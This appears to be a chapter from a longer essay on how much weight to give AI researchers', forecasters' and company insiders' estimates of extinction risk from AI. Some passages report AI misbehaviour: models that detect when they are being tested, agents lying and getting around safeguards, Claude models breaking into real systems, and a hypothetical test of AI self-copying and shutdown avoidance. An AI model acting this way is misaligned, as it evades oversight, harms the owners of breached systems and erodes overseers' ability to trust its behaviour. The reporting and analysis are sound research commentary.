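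### Whether the answers amount to a consensus

AI researchers have no consensus on the size of the risk. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median estimate was 5%, but answers varied so widely that reporting the median alone makes researchers seem to agree on a small number.

AI researchers are also divided on a main step in the argument for extinction risk. Grace and her co-authors asked them how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power, which Carlsmith's argument depends on, was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance.

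Researchers agree much more broadly on weaker claims. Seventy per cent of the AI Impacts respondents wanted more priority for safety research, and 78% of Field's thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Large majorities in both samples therefore reject the view that the subject is a distraction. Grace regards this as the main use of her survey. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, which would have been reassuring if true, and the survey showed that it was false. That modest conclusion holds despite most of the problems with wording and response rates, because it doesn't depend on whether the typical answer should have been 3% or 8%.

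More survey answers of the same kind would add little. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question and warned that their answers probably reflect published polls of experts. Human respondents also read about such polls, and a researcher with no firm opinion may write 5% because other researchers did.

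Climate scientists reach agreed statements differently, through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body whose teams of scientists assess the published evidence, answer reviewers' objections and say how confident they are in each finding. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that the conference learn from that example, and acknowledges that consensus-building is "something most AI researchers have never actively worked on". The proposal does not assume that researchers will agree on everything, and the process is meant to bring out debate and uncertainty. Such an assessment could separate the technical parts of the risk argument from the rest and record exactly where specialists disagree. It would also require the people writing it to study the arguments before giving an opinion. Only about one in ten respondents to the AI Impacts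 survey said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

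## How well AI researchers and others have forecast AI

Someone can be very good at training AI systems but poor at predicting their effects on the world. People have made forecasts about AI since the 1950s, and enough of these have come due to give some idea of who tends to be right. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way, so the main difficulty is deciding how much a forecaster's record on other questions should count.

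### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein, the psychologists who worked out when intuition becomes reliable, began as opponents. Klein had studied fire commanders who sensed when to leave a burning building, and nurses who spotted infections in premature babies before blood tests showed them. Kahneman had spent his career studying bad judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he watched officer candidates in a group exercise and felt sure which of them would make good leaders, then learned that his predictions were close to worthless.

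Kahneman and Klein came to agree that the nurses' judgments were more reliable than Kahneman's because of a regular environment and practice with good feedback. The nurses had both, but Kahneman did not when he predicted officers' later careers. He had felt very sure of those predictions, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

They also pointed out that professionals can be skilled at one part of their job and poor at another without noticing where the skill stops, which they called fractionated expertise. An engineer who is good at predicting which training runs will work may feel equally confident predicting how governments will respond to the finished model, despite having no practice at it.

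Humanity has never gone extinct, and nobody has learned which signs precede extinction. People who forecast what AI models will be able to do next year at least find out soon whether they were right.

### Early forecasts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions over roughly two decades from 284 people whose job was to comment or advise on politics and economics. Events in these fields rarely repeat, and nobody tracks whose predictions were right. The experts did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own subject than experts from other fields. The experts' accuracy fell closer to chance as they predicted further ahead.

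Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In forecasting tournaments run for the American intelligence agencies, a small share of volunteers, the original superforecasters, did much better than the rest year after year. But their questions usually had answers within about a year, so their record is little evidence of how well they can forecast events as distant as 2100.

AI researchers forecast badly at first. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took nearly forty years to come true, and the theorem prediction arguably took longer.

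In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the year. They also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed in 2016 that their dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person had arrived at a prediction, and they agreed that the finding did not hold. People still cite it as proof that AI researchers know nothing special about the future of AI.

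Recent forecasts have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating how fast AI would progress. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that year moved to 2047. A shift of 13 years in a single year means the earlier forecast was not very firm.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tried to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning.

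The organisers gave prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They could not wait until 2100 to score the questions about extinction, so on those they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard about each other's views, but it cannot reward anyone for being right about extinction.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the two groups were supposed to "converge on good predictions" after talking. They still disagreed after months of discussion with money at stake.

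In 2023 the institute tried again with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical, chosen because they disagreed. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the sources of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best one they found, a test showing that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, would on average have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups' forecasts.

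The two sides' forecasts were much closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how fast the world changes.

Timing explains less of the gap in the original tournament. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about superintelligence, would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Superforecasters gave about 75%, and the five AI experts who answered gave 87%. If most superforecasters expected such AI within the century and still put the chance of extinction well below 1%, they must have thought people would probably control it, or at least survive it.

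### How the tournament's short-run forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three were standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

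| What happened | AI experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The rapid improvement of language models lies behind all four results, so I treat them as a single piece of evidence, which favours the experts' view of AI progress by roughly 3 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would favour that view by about 65 to 1.

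Even that result may overstate the experts' forecasting skill. Specialists and superforecasters both expected too much progress in climate technology, and the specialists were further off. Specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. People who work on a technology may simply expect it to advance quickly, and this optimism can look like foresight in fields where progress turns out to be fast.

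Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, which is a reason to prefer a group's median to the opinion of any one member, however eminent.

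### Forecasts for 2025

A different set of people did rather well a few years later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored the predictions that 421 volunteers had made for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction. The volunteers were more a sample of young enthusiasts and worriers than of AI researchers.

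| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
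| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted test scores well, especially on FrontierMath, where the best score had been only 2% when the survey opened. They had more trouble predicting effects outside the laboratory. They were probably more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone, yet they expected only about half the revenue that the three companies reached. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

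One question was closely related to catastrophic risk. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the danger that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise the rating. Many respondents had argued that a model could not devise a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. But they had overlooked that a model could reach the "high" rating more easily by giving useful help to someone with basic training.

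People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than people who expected such machines later. The predictions of the group with the earlier date were no more accurate, and if anything slightly less accurate.

### A panel of experts and a corrected question

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a larger group of specialists for monthly forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations with superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasts hardly differed between the kinds of expert. Computer scientists predicted much the same future as economists, which counts against the idea that a computer science degree gives special insight into where AI is going.

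The panel's most quoted early result, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, was wrong as first reported. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The questionnaire had asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality, which is different from the probability that it happens. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The panellist should then expect 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15%, or about 22% of the panel, to choose "rapid".

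Readers on an online forum spotted the problem, and the institute corrected the wording. In fact, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Nobody can derive a probability from that figure, particularly since some panellists may have misunderstood the question.

One of the clearer questions has already been answered. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or help substantially in solving one. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than a year after the paper came out and fourteen years before the deadline. The median forecast was respectable, but probably few of the experts expected a solution so soon.

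### What forecasters had to predict in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has given forecasters a convenient quantity to predict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a given reliability, usually half the time. It is a measure of difficulty, and the model itself may finish in minutes. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each AI agent on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

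P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when t equals h. A horizon for 80% success is shorter because it requires more reliability.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

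Specialists struggled to keep up with this progress. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that opened on 20 April 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, when the longest horizon so far was 1.5 hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the increase predicted for the rest of the year had happened in under three weeks.

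Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has forecast AI for years, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as a high estimate. Within weeks, a new model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December. In November METR measured 27 hours, which is much closer to the January forecast than to the revised one.

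That doesn't quite show that the January forecast was better. METR had changed its tasks, and long horizons are hard to measure because few tasks take people several days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, the true horizon behind an estimate of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

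The horizon may not show how well AI does work outside a test. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI has reported about its own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside the company. Forecasters can also predict test scores well and still misjudge what follows from them, as the volunteers in Epoch AI's study did when they badly underestimated revenue.

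### Whether a good record counts for anything on extinction

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 settled short-run questions did not show whose long-run forecasts to believe, as the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero, meaning that the best forecasters were about as worried as the worst.

The tournament was a weak test of whether more accurate forecasters worry less about extinction from AI. Only a few of its 38 questions concerned AI, and participants differed little in accuracy, so a modest connection could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the result counts against the claim that good forecasters have looked into extinction from AI and dismissed it. Superforecasters as a group gave it a low probability, but the more accurate participants in the tournament were no less worried than the others.

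Short-run forecasts bear indirectly on extinction risk, because most scenarios for losing control of AI require very capable systems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. People who accept those figures and had expected slow progress should have become more worried over the past year. The superforecasters' surprise at AI's test scores is therefore some reason to think their 0.38% estimate for extinction was too low.

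Predicting benchmarks accurately is not a reason to believe the experts' 3%. Joseph Carlsmith's argument for risk has six premises, and test scores are mainly evidence about whether anyone can build a sufficiently capable system. A forecaster could predict every benchmark perfectly and have no idea whether such a system would seek power or whether governments could stop it. The panel's 2% and 10% depend on both of those questions.

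Forecasts of human extinction are also hard to test because the event is unlikely and there is only one trial. If 100 independent civilisations faced the same danger, a 3% risk would destroy about three of them and a 0.38% risk would probably destroy none or one, so an observer could begin to tell which estimate was better. For humanity alone, the experts gave a 97% chance of surviving AI until 2100, and the superforecasters gave 99.62%. The ratio between these is about 1.03, so 75 years of survival would be almost no evidence for the superforecasters over the experts. Only the intermediate steps can separate the two views, and the two groups made similar predictions about many of those.

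The next large set of tournament questions comes due in 2030. The results may show whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead differ from everyone else in their views about extinction.

### Whether anyone is an expert on this

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI might transform the world this century. In *AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the "Experts," Stand* (2021), he wrote that there was no expert consensus for or against his claims, because no field of experts studied the subject. AI researchers know how to build systems and economists know about growth, but neither profession trained people to forecast when AI would transform the world. Karnofsky still estimated a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 and roughly even odds that it would arrive by 2060. He thought that waiting for a mature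 field could mean waiting until it was too late to act.

A person who rejects the risk because no recognised experts have established it can't then cite experts who have established that there is no risk. But a mature field catches mistakes that a handful of people who share assumptions may miss. Much of the research Karnofsky relied on came from Open Philanthropy's own staff. He was open about this, and it doesn't make the research wrong, but outsiders had checked much less of it than climate scientists would expect in their own field.

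Karnofsky's description is less accurate than it was, because several organisations now forecast AI capabilities and publish their errors, which is the start of a field. Some people have shown real skill at forecasting about a year ahead, at least on standard tests, but nobody has shown skill at forecasting extinction. People who have studied the risk closely know relevant things that others don't, such as how models behave when given signs that they aren't being monitored, but this knowledge doesn't prove that they are good at forecasting.

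In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but extinction from AI has no past cases and no comparable theory. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement. The usual way to check such judgement is to score many forecasts, which doesn't work for very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about the risk are more likely to study it.

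Their argument is partly about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could reasonably be expected to accept, and that a number based on a hunch is not such a reason. They do not object to policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low. Narayanan does not object to forecasting itself, since he co-wrote the expert panel's 2025 paper with Murphy and others.

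The unreliability of these estimates is a persuasive argument against a law that depends on the risk being 10% rather than 1%. It is a less persuasive argument for doing nothing, because an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. A government that leaves AI companies alone is also acting on a view about how dangerous they are, usually without stating it. Governments have long planned for nuclear war without a reliable estimate of its probability. The more a policy costs, the more its justification depends on the estimate, and requiring companies to report accidents costs far less than closing their data centres.

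The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) wrote *Stop trusting the extinction math* in response to an Anthropic researcher's p(doom) estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. Shendruk argues that a percentage makes people think the risk has been measured, whereas p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". Because no data support the figure, readers end up trusting the reputation of whoever gave it. Shendruk's own article shows how easily such estimates change as people repeat them, since it restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030".

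Shendruk is right that nobody measured the 10%, but the number makes the researcher's meaning clearer. "AI could kill all humans" could describe a one-in-ten chance or a one-in-a-million chance, and a reader who wants to disagree needs to know which. People go wrong when they treat a clear statement of opinion as a precise measurement.

Shendruk's article goes too far in claiming that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's. In the tournament, both experts and superforecasters easily beat the public on questions that had been resolved. Combining forecasts also improved accuracy on those questions, though Shendruk dismisses it as turning many baseless numbers into one. Nobody knows whether either advantage extends to forecasts of extinction.

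Cotra has worried about AI risk for years but accepts much of the sceptics' case. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk itself, but shares their reluctance to let governments act on claims that science has not established. Cotra compares science to a court, which ignores rumours even when they are probably true, because rules that admitted them would do more harm overall. Likewise, Cotra argues, a government that felt free to act on speculation would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write sensible rules for AI.

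Cotra calls the arguments about superintelligence speculative but does not mean it as an insult. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and scientists took roughly eighty years to reach a rough consensus. He was speculating, and he was right about the warming. Many other speculators of the 1890s were wrong, and a government at the time could not easily have told him apart from them.

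Cotra fears that AI will not allow eighty years. METR's own research shows how hard it is to study AI tools while they are changing. In a randomised trial with early 2025 tools, experienced programmers worked slightly more slowly when they used AI, but the study came out as the next generation of tools was arriving. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with tools from late 2025, it could not study them in the same way, because some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on rather than risk having to do their normal tasks without AI.

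Cotra thinks scientists may reach agreement in time to support serious technical standards. People used to argue about whether anyone would connect AI agents to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and people now do both. Researchers can study thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards, so agreement about how AI systems misbehave looks quite achievable. Agreement on a probability of extinction is much less likely, because experiments on today's systems can't show how governments and companies will treat more powerful ones. But scientists may not need to agree on that probability to set technical standards, just as engineers can agree on how to build a safe reactor without agreeing on the chance of a nuclear war.

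## What people inside AI companies know, and what may bias them

Outside scientists can study AI misbehaviour that becomes public, but companies decide what most outsiders get to see. An insider, meaning a current or former employee of a company that builds the most advanced AI, may have used models that outsiders cannot try, read about incidents that never reached the press, and heard what managers plan to build next. This access is different from expertise, and it can give even a junior employee knowledge that outside experts lack.

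Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how large the gap between insiders' and outsiders' knowledge can be. On 15 July, the date the report describes, only Anthropic's staff could use its most capable model. A professor who judged the company's capabilities that day by its public products was assessing a less capable model.

People inside AI companies can miss things even when they have access to the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of security tests, which found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, the company noticed that the search had missed some, and among these it found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic had apparently been unaware of it for about seven months. A wider search of roughly 481 million records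 found nothing else as serious.

### What the speakers could have seen

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training AI models, most of it at OpenAI. In a post, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff did not grasp what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race. This comparison is useful testimony because few people have worked at both companies, although Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic.

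Coxon also told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that models now detect when somebody is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He observed this on the job, but his central warning, the most widely read from an insider that year, is a prediction that companies under pressure to race will cut corners. He said in the same interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, so the warning did not expose any secret wrongdoing by the company.

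Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. If Anthropic had such a plan, Hubinger would almost certainly know about it, so his statement that it has none is close to decisive. His risk estimate, however, depends on future inventions, governments and competitors, which he can't predict any better than other well-informed people can. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, says that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

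Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is only one person's impression, but it is inside information, because outsiders can't easily survey a company by rank. It doesn't show that senior staff worry because of secrets they have learned, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and people who were worried from the start now hold many of the top jobs.

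Paul Christiano's September warning about losing control of AI relies much less on access. He left OpenAI in 2021, and the models he worked on there are now far behind the frontier. He later worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute, which tested some models before release, so he may have seen more recent ones. But he cites no private evidence in the warning as Chivers quotes it. Its weight comes from his long study of the problem, including an influential 2016 paper on AI safety that he wrote with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

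In the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 people from leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the statement, leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, and they are well placed to report what their companies believe, but the belief could still be wrong. The further claim that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them is a forecast.

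The statement does not mention extinction and gives no probability, although some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, wrote that the recent pace of progress "has been a shock". His comment is useful evidence about the speed of progress, but it also suggests that his inside access had not made him good at predicting what would come next.

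### What METR learned from private evidence

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, has also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a fuller internal version. The report judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

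The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. A professor with only the public version could have reasoned perfectly and still overrated the monitoring. Recognising what the examples implied took expertise, but no amount of expertise could have replaced them. Although METR thought less of this one safeguard, it still judged the risk to be low.

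Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed only minor points in response to its comments. Readers still can't inspect the withheld examples, so they have to rely on METR's description of what those examples show.

A second comparison concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the public report, the speed-up had "not yet" reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company found it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public wording sounded much more certain than the private wording, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's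 Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. The first figure measures how fast the models improve and the second how fast staff work, and these can differ because an engineer who sets up ten experiments in a day may still wait a week for the results. An outsider who heard only the second figure from a sincere employee could easily get a badly wrong idea of how fast the company was progressing.

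METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers go faster. That motive is reasonable for a company and possibly good for the world, since faster competitors are part of the danger. But the redactions prevent outsiders from assessing the argument for themselves. Readers can judge an argument without relying on the authority of the person who makes it only if that person is free to publish it.

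### Reasons to doubt insiders in both directions

Insiders have an obvious financial reason to play down the risk. Many hold shares in their company that would lose value if governments decided its next product was too dangerous to build. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion.

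People who own no shares in an AI company can also be too optimistic about their own work. Yoshua Bengio spent his career in universities, yet he admits to years of motivated reasoning in an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He describes "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved, and says he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. Safety researchers at AI companies face a similar temptation. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is to build powerful AI responsibly so that competitors have to raise their standards. He may be right that this will work, but someone who wanted to go on building AI would also hope that it would.

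Critics also suspect the opposite bias, because a company's warning can serve as advertising and a researcher who resigns dramatically may gain a large audience. Coxon insisted that the staff's fear was "not a marketing stunt". The post had more than 115 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

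Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, explains why these numbers are weak evidence about who was right. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more of them repeat it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones. Lichtenberg also suggests that Coxon's audience was more willing to listen because the public had turned against data centres earlier in the year.

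The people giving these warnings also know one another, so their opinions are far from independent. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) supports both Coxon and Hubinger, his former manager. Benton was leaving for METR, which began as a team inside a nonprofit that Christiano founded.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because of its staff's social ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and only as much authority over Anthropic as the company allows. These are good reasons to want a regulator with legal powers, but weaker reasons to dismiss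 what METR found. Friendship should make reviewers lenient, yet METR's reviewers criticized Anthropic's monitoring. The ties give more reason to doubt METR's agreement that the risk was low, although a shared outlook could also make everyone involved too worried.

### Whether the warnings count against the speakers' interests

People generally give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interest. American courts usually exclude second-hand statements but make an exception for some of this kind, on the theory that people seldom invent things that harm them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company would call its product safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous, and would otherwise admit to a danger. Reassurance from the company would be weak evidence, multiplying the odds of safety by 95/80, or about 1.2. An admission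 would multiply the odds of danger by 20/5, or 4.

This advantage mostly disappears if the company benefits from issuing warnings. If warnings attract investors, the company might issue one 60% of the time when the product is dangerous and 50% of the time when it is safe. A warning would then multiply the odds of danger by only 1.2. Whether the 2026 warnings have this advantage therefore depends on how much each one harmed whoever issued it.

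Coxon's case is the strongest. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have vested after six. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, but attacked that company too in the warning. Fame may have been some compensation, though after Sharma's resignation nobody could have counted on 115 million views. This is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but it doesn't show that the prediction was accurate, since people often give up money for mistaken beliefs.

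Hubinger risked less by giving his estimate. Anthropic presents itself as the cautious company, and Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, so an employee who says "greater than 10 percent" isn't contradicting his boss. But admitting that the company has no plan for superintelligence would be poor marketing for a company that was about to sell shares. As evidence of Hubinger's sincerity, Benton points out that Hubinger has worked on the problem for almost a decade, since before there was money in language models. That makes greed an unlikely explanation for his views, but someone who has spent that long on a problem also has a reason to believe it is important.

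Signing the July statement took little courage for an employee whose chief executive had also signed it. The signatories asked for tools to control the pace of all the companies together, which would not put any signatory's employer behind its rivals. The request still went somewhat against the companies' interests, because industries seldom ask governments to develop ways to slow them down.

Replying in October to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, Amodei listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money or goodwill, including strict filters on biological information, support for state AI laws, the delayed release of a model called Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Calvin, by contrast, listed items such as $500 billion in deals for computing power and the loss of an earlier commitment to stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz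 (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases. The sacrifices are decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders take some dangers seriously, but weak evidence that they fear extinction in particular, since a company might filter biological information only because it fears an ordinary terrorist attack.

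Christiano's warning is harder to classify. He had no AI company salary to lose by giving it, but he has long been known for taking this risk seriously, and being proved wrong would hurt his reputation.

### Bengio's call to leave

Bengio's letter, published on 8 October, urges people who prioritize safety to leave the leading AI companies. He thinks safety teams there are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledges that insiders have a serious reason to stay, since they have "vastly more information and resources than the public does". He is also open about his own interest. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and the letter asks people to join efforts like it.

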